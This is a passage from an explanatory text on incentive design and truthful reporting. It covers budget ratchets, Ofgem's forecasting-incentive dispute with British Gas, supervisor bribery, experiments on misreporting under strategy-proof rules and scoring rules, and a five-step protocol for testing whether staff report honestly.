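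Later studies used company records. In 2002 Andrew Leone and Steve Rock found that a multinational raised its business units' budgets after a good year by more than it cut them after an equally bad one. In 2011 Jan Bouwens and Peter Kroos found that retail managers whose stores had done well for three quarters sold less in the fourth, which would help keep the next target down. This fits the theory, though sales may also slow because customers have already bought what they need.

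Laboratory experiments can rule out that kind of explanation, because the researcher sets each player's ability. In 1999 David Cooper and colleagues reported an experiment in which Chinese students and managers played the parts of firms and planners. Many efficient firms revealed their efficiency at first, but hiding it became more common as players gained experience. People may therefore respond honestly to a new bonus plan until they see what happens to the targets.

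Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested whether a labour market changes this. Workers held back substantially when they had no alternative employer, but competition almost eliminated the effect, whether it favoured firms or workers. In practice, this protection depends on whether other employers can see what a worker has achieved, which is easier when the worker is a salesperson than when they are in the middle of a production line.

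### Ways to weaken the ratchet

The most direct remedy is to fix terms for several years, as the Soviet reform did for five years and Ofgem for eight. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner who can commit always does at least as well as one who cannot. But a new planner may not feel bound by a predecessor's promises, and long plans are hard to write, especially if they must allow for information that arrives later. Fixed terms also go out of date. Freixas and colleagues cite Holmström's result that revising targets by a formula announced in advance generally works better than never revising them.

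Job rotation keeps a manager's report this year from affecting her own target next year. Suppose the component's cost depends on the plant, and the manager keeps the plant's profit. If headquarters replaces her after a year, she loses nothing by revealing a low cost. Headquarters nets 20 in the first year and 25 in the second, when it knows what to offer her successor. But a manager who is about to leave has little reason to make improvements that take time. If the low cost comes from her own skill, rotation helps only if whoever sets her next target does not see her record.

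With relative targets, headquarters sets each plant's terms according to how similar plants performed, so a manager's own results barely affect her target unless she and her colleagues agree to hold back together. The plants must be alike, or headquarters will mistake a difficult site for a badly run one.

Competition helps keep honesty worthwhile because the agent can leave for a rival. If rivals would let a division with a known low cost earn 12 next year, a low-cost division that reports honestly earns 8 this year and 12 next year, the same total as if it had posed as high-cost. Headquarters no longer has to pay extra in the first year, but it must match the rivals' offer to keep the division.

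Preventing the agent from leaving can also help. A high-cost division that took 8 units for 36 and then had to supply another 8 for 16 would lose 12 over the two years, so it would turn down the first deal. Laffont and Tirole mention a related finding by David Baron and David Besanko that the types can be separated in the first year when the firm must stay and the regulator must treat it fairly.

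### British Gas against Ofgem

Promises about future terms are useful only if both sides agree on what they cover. A dispute over Ofgem's forecasting incentive for local electricity networks shows how hard that can be.

In 2013 Ofgem announced that a company would earn only its cost of capital if it forecast and then spent exactly what Ofgem estimated to be its efficient cost. Companies asked for easier terms, and Ofgem refused. Ofgem also said it would base its estimates on the most efficient quarter of the 14 networks.

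Ten of the networks then submitted revised plans. Ofgem thought all ten had overestimated the rise in their input prices and underestimated their savings from smart-grid technology, so it further reduced its own estimates of their costs. This cut their allowances by about £750 million and meant that none would receive an upfront reward. In its draft decision of July 2014, Ofgem therefore moved the break-even point from 100% of its estimate to 102.9%. The matrix still made an honest forecast the most profitable, because every company's upfront payment rose by the same percentage of its estimated cost. But the change cost consumers about £290 million.

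British Gas, which pays network charges and recovers them from its customers, appealed. It argued that easier terms could not improve the companies' plans, which they had already submitted. It said companies would also expect the same leniency next time and take less care to avoid high forecasts. Ofgem could announce a different matrix before the next round if it wanted one, and it had never promised that somebody would win a reward however poor the forecasts were.

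Ofgem agreed that the change could not affect plans it had already received, but said it was protecting its credibility for later rounds. Estimates based on the most efficient quarter of companies implied that some companies would beat them, and Ofgem itself had changed the standard by cutting the estimates afterwards. If good forecasts could lose their reward like this, companies would have less reason to provide them. Ofgem also argued that consumers benefited overall, since the combined changes reduced the companies' revenue by £372 million. British Gas replied that consumers would have benefited from the lower estimates anyway.

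In September 2015 the CMA ruled that Ofgem had not been wrong to adjust the matrix, because the late cuts came without warning and concerned costs that were hard to forecast. But it found the adjustment too large. Ofgem had said at a hearing that it wanted about four of the 14 networks to qualify for rewards, but six met the cut-off it had set for an upfront reward, which was 110.4% of its estimate. Ofgem had chosen that figure for its draft decision and kept it when the networks' scores changed.

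The CMA lowered the cut-off to 107.77%. The ten companies' combined upfront penalty rose from £3 million to £81 million, and their revenue over eight years fell by about £105 million, including the effect on tax. When the CMA proposed a reduction, the companies objected but Ofgem did not.

Both sides argued that Ofgem should keep its commitments. British Gas wanted it to keep to the published matrix, and Ofgem wanted to honour the expectations its method had created. The CMA's compromise seems sensible, because a company's payment depends on both the estimate and the matrix, and fixing only one gives the company little protection. Ofgem later replaced the scheme, so later forecasts cannot show which side was right about the effect on honesty. The right to appeal did at least make Ofgem explain, and partly reverse, a change it had barely justified in its published decisions.

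### Supervisors who could take a bribe

A headquarters that doubts a division's report can have someone check it, such as an auditor or a plant supervisor. But the division may pay that person to keep quiet. In 1986 Tirole analysed this problem in a hierarchy with a principal, a supervisor and an agent.

Suppose that when the component's cost is low, a supervisor finds proof of it half the time. He can hide the proof but cannot forge it. If he is honest and costs nothing to employ, headquarters' average profit for one year rises from 20 to 22.25. When he finds proof, headquarters orders 8 units for 16 and pays no rent. When he finds none, a low cost is less likely than before, so headquarters can raise the high-cost order from 4 units to 5.

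But an order of 5 units gives a low-cost division a rent of 10, so it would pay up to 10 to suppress the proof. Headquarters must therefore offer the supervisor a reward for proof that is worth at least as much to him as the largest bribe the division would pay. A bribe is usually worth less to the supervisor than it costs the division, because it may have to take the form of an awkward favour and might be discovered. If he values it at half its cost, the reward must be half the rent. Headquarters can also make the bribe smaller by ordering less from a high-cost division, since that reduces the low-cost division's rent.

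| Value of a bribe to the supervisor, as a share of its cost | High-cost order | Rent at stake | Reward for proof | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (he is honest) | 5 | 10 | 0 | 22.25 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |

If bribes reach the supervisor at full value, headquarters has to pay him everything that his proof saves, so it gains nothing by employing him.

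The reward can cause other problems. Whether the supervisor finds proof depends partly on luck, so if he dislikes risk, as Tirole assumed, headquarters must pay him more on average to take the job. If he can forge proof, a reward may lead him to accuse honest divisions or to demand money for leaving them alone.

Neither side can enforce a bribe in court, so they have to trust each other, which is easier if they work together for years. Even so, the students in Arnold's experiment kept nearly all their agreements to lie after only brief anonymous chats. Rotating supervisors makes such trust harder to build, but a newcomer knows less about the plant. If rotation in the example ended bribery but halved the supervisor's chance of finding proof, headquarters would net 21.1, the same as if it kept the experienced supervisor and paid him the reward of 4.5.

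## Testing whether people report truthfully in practice

The calculations so far assume that managers report truthfully unless they would gain by lying. In practice, some people lie even when honesty would benefit them more, usually because they misunderstand the rules, while others tell the truth even when they would gain by lying. A designer has to know which is happening, because a clearer explanation of the rules helps a confused manager but may also show an honest one how much she could gain by lying.

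### Misranking when honesty is the best policy

Mistakes are hard to spot in a real matching system because nobody else knows what an applicant wants. The Israeli match for graduate study in psychology is an exception. Since 2014 it has used a form of deferred acceptance in which applicants, like the West Point cadets, rank each place together with its terms. Some programmes offer places both with and without funding. The funding is prestigious and has no conditions, and applicants' rankings stay private, so an applicant who ranks the unfunded place higher has almost certainly made a mistake.

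Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 in which this mistake could be detected. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant had ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out, even though the organisers had told applicants in many ways to rank honestly. The true error rate is probably higher, since the researchers could not tell when someone had failed to put a favourite programme first. But applicants whom no programme would accept made the mistake twice as often as the others, and it did not affect their result.

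Low expectations seem to cause some of the misranking. Hassidim and his co-authors also reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which people ranked cash prizes after getting a hint about their place in the queue. The same person was about three times as likely to misrank after the worst hint as after the best one. Misranking was associated with a loss of about a third of average earnings.

Some people misreport even in a well-established system. American medical students have ranked hospital posts through a central match for decades, with plenty of advice available. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 of them after they had submitted their lists and before they learned the results. About 17% said that their list did not show their true preferences, but only 5% said they had ranked strategically. Most of the others whose lists differed from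 their preferences cited reasons such as family or location, and may have taken "preferences" to mean only professional ones.

The 5% is the safer measure of misunderstanding in that survey, though it may be too low. In Israel, people admitted to less misranking in a survey than their lists revealed. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, cites an experiment by Rees-Jones and a colleague, who gave students who had just been through the medical match a paid exercise with the same algorithm. In that exercise, 23% of the students misranked.

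### A scoring rule that works better unexplained

The quadratic scoring rule gives an honest forecast the highest average payoff, but a forecaster who dislikes risk may still misreport. The binarized scoring rule is meant to solve this by using the forecaster's score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. People should prefer a higher chance of the same prize, whatever their attitude to risk.

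Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students in Pittsburgh. The computer picked a red or a blue urn, showed each participant the chance that it was red, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report that chance. Someone who reported a chance of q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. If the chance of red is 80%, the possible reports compare as follows.

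| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The researchers told everybody that an honest report gave the best chance of winning. They varied what else people learned.

| Further information | False reports |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| A description of the payment rule in words | 24.5% |
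| The description, the winning chances for each report, and feedback | 41.5% |
| All of that, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |

People who saw the numbers tended to move their reports towards 50%. One participant explained that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. In another group, people saw no numbers at first but learned after each round what chance of the prize their reports had given them. The share of false reports in that group rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

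The payments seem to be the main problem. When the researchers dropped the forecasting task and asked 162 people to choose a pair of winning chances, most failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance. People's attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses the same data and confirms the pull towards 50%. This makes a statistical error unlikely but does not show that other people would behave the same way.

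Such a bias can hide differences that a firm wants to know about. Danz and his co-authors repeated an earlier study of confidence and competition, using the same scoring rule. Without the numbers, men rated their chance of winning a contest 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the numbers, the gap was 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. A headquarters that collected sales forecasts this way might conclude that its strong and weak territories were similar.

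It could keep the formula secret, but the researchers are uncomfortable with that, since incentives are supposed to lead people towards the truth. Salespeople would also soon work out the formula, because they can compare their forecasts with their pay every quarter. Another difficulty is that, in the table, an error of 10 points lowers the chance of winning by only one point, so anyone drawn to the safer-looking option loses very little by choosing it. Ofgem's matrix had the same weakness.

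### Making it obvious that honesty pays

The second-price auction for the shared machine shows why people miss a dominant strategy. A's manager, who values the machine at 60, may think that a sealed bid of 70 can only help, since she will not have to pay 70. She must consider what the others might bid to see that raising her bid from 60 to 70 can only win her the machine when she has to pay more than the 60 it is worth to her.

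Headquarters could instead raise the price gradually until only one manager is left. At a price of 40, A's manager earns nothing if she quits, and she cannot lose by planning to stay until 60. At 61 she still earns nothing by quitting and can only lose by staying. She never has to think about anyone else's bid. The two auctions are equivalent in theory, but in 1987 John Kagel and colleagues found that people bid differently in them. Each participant took part in 30 auctions of one kind, for a prize whose cash value they knew. The price matched the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in 76% of the rising-price auctions and in no more than 20% of the sealed-bid ones. Later experiments have found the same pattern.

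In 2017 Li defined this difference formally. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a participant could first depart from honesty, the worst possible outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing. The rising-price auction meets this definition. The sealed-bid auction does not, because an honest bid of 60 may earn nothing, while a bid of 70 may earn something.

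Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms also give some protection against collusion, because no group can make all its members better off by departing from honesty. Li proves this by considering the first member of the group to depart. If she ends up better off, then when she departed, some possible result of departing was better for her than some possible result of honesty, so honesty was not obviously best. In the software example under the Groves mechanism, B's and C's managers both gained by claiming 100, so headquarters could not make that rule obviously strategy-proof by running it in stages. Li's result does not rule out collusion with side payments, such as A paying B to drop out of the auction early.

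The American telecoms regulator used the idea in an auction that ended in 2017 and sold $19.8 billion of radio spectrum. To free the frequencies, it offered television stations falling prices to go off the air. At each price, a station could accept the offer or leave the auction and keep broadcasting. The software that set the offers had to avoid interference among up to 3,000 stations, and most stations could not have checked its calculations. A station only needed to know what staying on the air was worth to it and leave when the offer fell below that amount.

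Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed that deferred acceptance generally has no obviously strategy-proof version for applicants. Even when a rule passes Li's test, that may not be enough to get truthful reports. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) compared four ways to ration a fixed supply. An obviously strategy-proof version did no better than asking people what they wanted. Letting people see the provisional effect of their reports before making them final helped a great deal, but feedback made reports worse in the scoring-rule experiment. A designer therefore has to test feedback with the particular rule it will accompany.

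### Describing a rule so that people trust it

An organisation that cannot change its matching rule can still change how it describes the rule. The usual description of deferred acceptance goes through the rounds of offers and rejections, and people need a proof to see that ranking posts honestly is safe. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) gives an equivalent two-step description. The organisation first uses everyone else's rankings to work out which posts a person could have, called her menu. It then gives her the post she ranked highest on that menu.

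Ana, the engineer, wanted Paris, then Rome, then Oslo. To find her menu, headquarters leaves her out and lets the managers make the offers. Ben goes to Paris, Cleo goes to Rome and nobody goes to Oslo. The Paris manager prefers Ben to Ana, but the Rome manager prefers Ana to Cleo, so Ana's menu is Rome and Oslo. She gets Rome, as before. Her own list had no effect on the menu, so ranking Oslo above Rome could only have hurt her.

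Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tried five descriptions on 542 people, some Cornell students and others recruited online. Each person then ranked four prizes in ten paid rounds against computerised opponents and took a test on whether a false ranking could ever help.

| What participants learned | Score on the test | Honest rankings |
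|---|---|---|
| The usual rounds of offers | 56% | 56% |
| The two steps, with full details of how to find the menu | 58% | 50% |
| The two steps only | 71% | 59% |
| A textbook definition of the property, in everyday words | 62% | 53% |
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |

Of those who learned the usual rounds, 76% could work out a result correctly on the first attempt. Yet they barely did better on the test than people who had learned almost nothing, so people can evidently understand how the procedure runs without realising that honesty is safe.

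Even the best description raised honest ranking only modestly. People who scored below about 75% on the test of understanding ranked honestly around half the time, whatever their exact score, while most of those who scored higher did so 80–100% of the time. High scorers may also differ in other ways, so training everyone past 75% might not produce the same honesty. The researchers also never simply advised people to rank honestly, as many organisations would.

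### Managers who leave money on the table

Economic theory also predicts more lying than actually occurs. In 2001 John Evans and three colleagues reported experiments in which managers could keep any budget they did not need. Many padded their requests by less than they could have. Some people are clearly reluctant to lie, even when nobody can catch them.

The broadest evidence comes from experiments in which people roll a die in private and get paid according to the number they report. The researcher cannot check any one report, but knows how often each number should come up. In 2019, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined the results of 90 papers of this general kind, covering about 40,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

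People can be much less honest in budget requests. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, had students act as managers with a cost between 4,000 and 6,000 units of play money. The experimenters funded any request up to 6,000, so a manager who cared only about money would always have asked for 6,000. Honesty here is the share of the available slack that the manager leaves unclaimed. With a cost of 4,743, for instance, a request of 5,216 claims 473 of the 1,257 available and leaves 62%.

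Managers who kept all the slack left about 19% unclaimed. Those who had to split it equally with an assistant left only about 10%, even though an adjusted exchange rate made padding pay them just as much. It made no difference whether the assistant could see the true cost. The gap between 19% and 10% is modest evidence, since it is significant only on a one-sided test.

Church and colleagues think that sharing the slack with an assistant gives managers an excuse to pad the budget. Of the 44 managers who shared the slack, 43 believed that the assistant wanted a padded budget. Generosity seems a weaker explanation, because in another group, where managers could choose how to divide the slack, they took 80% for themselves in most cases.

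In the second experiment, the assistants first stated how much they wanted the budget padded. Managers who learned that their assistant wanted an honest budget left 62% of the slack unclaimed. Those whose assistant favoured padding left 23%, and those who heard nothing left 25%. Each group had only 14 to 16 managers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

When a bonus plan pays a whole department for beating its budget, a manager can tell herself that she is padding the budget for her team's sake. Sharing the whole firm's profits gives her less of an excuse, because slack in her budget then reduces her colleagues' pay.

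### Wording a false report as a lie

If people dislike lying, the wording of a reporting form could get them to report truthfully where payments cannot. Brown, Park and Velez (2026) tested this in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, using a problem that no ordinary mechanism can solve.

A principal hires two workers for a delicate task and a routine one. Each worker privately knows whether he is a beginner or an expert. The principal wants to pay experts more than beginners and to give the delicate task to the expert if there is only one. Two workers of the same level should split both tasks. The workers' payoffs are as follows.

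| Assignment | Value to a beginner | Value to an expert |
|---|---|---|
| High pay, half of each task | 4 | 4 |
| High pay, delicate task | 2 | 2 |
| Low pay, half of each task | 2 | 1 |
| Low pay, routine task | 4 | 0 |

Suppose the principal asks both workers for their level and believes them. An expert always does best by being honest. A beginner gets 2 if his colleague says "beginner" and 4 if his colleague says "expert", whatever he says himself. Honesty and lying are therefore both dominant strategies for him, but lying always adds 2 to his colleague's payoff. Two beginners get 4 each if they both claim to be experts, compared with 2 each if they are both honest.

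Redesigning the rules cannot remove this second equilibrium. Repullo proved in 1985 that in any mechanism that gives the principal what he wants, whatever the workers know about each other, beginners can send the messages that experts would send and get the same result as they get by lying in this mechanism.

The principal can at least make lying slightly risky by letting workers leave the question blank. If only one worker leaves it blank, the principal treats him as the opposite of what his colleague claims to be. If both do, the principal treats both as beginners. A beginner whose colleague leaves the question blank gets 2 by claiming to be an expert and 4 by telling the truth. Honesty is therefore his only dominant strategy, but he still loses nothing by lying as long as nobody uses the blank option.

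The experiment had four versions, which differed in whether workers could leave the question blank and whether they chose between neutral labels such as "Option A" or had to type a sentence such as "I am an expert". The 159 participants, at Texas A&M University, played three practice rounds and ten rounds that could count for money. In each round, a computer assigned the workers new levels at random and paired them with a third participant, the staffer. The staffer made no decisions but earned $5 if both reports were true, $3 if one was and $1 if neither was, so lying reduced the staffer's earnings.

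| Version | Beginners who reported truthfully | Workers who claimed to be experts in all ten rounds | Change in staffer's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 20.2% | 67% | – |
| Typed statements | 65.2% | 17% | +$0.90 |
| Neutral labels, blank option | 26.5% | 57% | +$0.29 |
| Typed statements, blank option | 51.1% | 14% | +$0.77 |

Workers lied much less when they had to type the lie. In both versions with typed statements, the chance that two workers both claimed to be experts when at least one was not fell by almost 40 percentage points. The blank option alone reduced it by 11 points, which could have been random variation. Experts told the truth at least 97% of the time in every version. The staffer's gains came almost entirely at the workers' expense, so the total payoff barely changed.

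The experiment was a weak test of the blank option, because workers used it so rarely that lying cost a beginner only 5 to 9 cents a round on average, much less than the $2 the lie was worth to his colleague. The typed statement was tested in an easy case, since a beginner gave up nothing for himself by being honest, whereas an honest division manager gives up her slack. Wording may work less well against lies that benefit the liar, and people may also get used to typing the statement. But it costs almost nothing to try. A budget form could ask the manager to complete the sentence "I expect this project to cost" instead of providing a box for the amount requested.

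### Do incentives displace honesty?

Some researchers fear that paying people to be honest, or checking up on them, makes them care less about honesty. Church and colleagues favour building norms of honesty over relying on audits and truth-inducing contracts, which they say are costly and sometimes increase stress and dissatisfaction. Their second experiment supports the value of norms, but it included no audits or contracts, so it does not show that these weaken norms.

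Other findings that seem to support the fear have simpler explanations. In the goal-setting study that Jensen cites, people lied more when they were paid for reaching the goal, but that payment rewarded lying. The scoring-rule experiment comes closer to supporting the fear, because the payment rewarded honesty and people reported less honestly once they saw how it worked. But the truth paid best, so someone who cared only about the prize would still have reported it. Moving away from it suggests confusion or a wish for safety more than a loss of concern for honesty.

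There is also evidence that incentives help. Danz and colleagues cite three studies in which paying for forecasts improved them, and three in which payments designed to reward honesty worked better than payments that were not. Audits made reports under the Groves mechanism far more truthful when managers could chat. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran and colleagues in which theoretically sound payments did not always produce better data than simply asking.

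Brown, Park and Velez come closest to combining the two approaches. Beginners who typed a statement reported truthfully less often when they had the blank option, which gave them a small financial reason to be honest. This looks like displacement, but about 9% of those beginners left the question blank, and a test covering both kinds of label found no significant effect of adding the option. None of these studies tests displacement more directly by paying people for honest budgets and then stopping. The evidence so far gives companies little reason to avoid rewarding honesty, but good reason to check that their staff understand the reward.

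### A test protocol

An organisation can look for these problems before it introduces a new rule. Five checks cover most of them.

1. **Check comprehension.** Ask staff what the rule implies for their own reports, not how it works. Gonczarowski and colleagues used true-or-false statements, including one that people who want to earn as much as possible must sometimes put the best-paying prize below first place. A score of 75–80% is a reasonable target, though it comes from a single experiment. This check misses people who understand the rule but do not act on it, such as a cautious forecaster who prefers a 75% chance either way.

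2. **Compute the gain from the best lie for each type.** Include lies that two people could tell together, and lies that pay off later, as when a low-cost division hides its cost to get better terms next year. The size of a loss matters too, since a lie that costs a few cents is hardly discouraged. The calculation misses types that the designer did not think of and motives other than money. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, therefore recommend looking at how people respond to the payments themselves. A firm can show staff the possible payoffs, without the reporting task, and see whether they choose the one meant for them.

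3. **Pilot the new rule against the existing one.** Assign units to the two rules at random, as the Army did with its job markets, so that a good year does not flatter the new rule. A short pilot misses what people learn later, which mattered a great deal in the ratchet experiments. A pilot among current staff also misses the effect on who joins and leaves, and a firm with eight divisions has too few for a clear answer.

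4. **Let participants talk to one another.** Run some sessions with private conversation and some without. Conversation made reports less truthful under the Groves mechanism but more truthful under profit sharing. The sessions can still miss deals that people make elsewhere, such as those that officers and units seem to have made in the Army's job markets.

5. **Compare reports with later outcomes.** Look for errors that mostly go in one direction, like the forecasts to Ofgem that turned out too high in all four sectors. This check misses the manager who pads her budget and then spends all of it, because her forecast will look perfect. It can also make an honest manager look dishonest if she finds a real saving. A ranking has no later outcome to compare it with, but the designer can include a pair of options that everyone should rank the same way, such as one job with and without a bonus.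 An employee who ranks the job without the bonus higher has probably misunderstood the rule.
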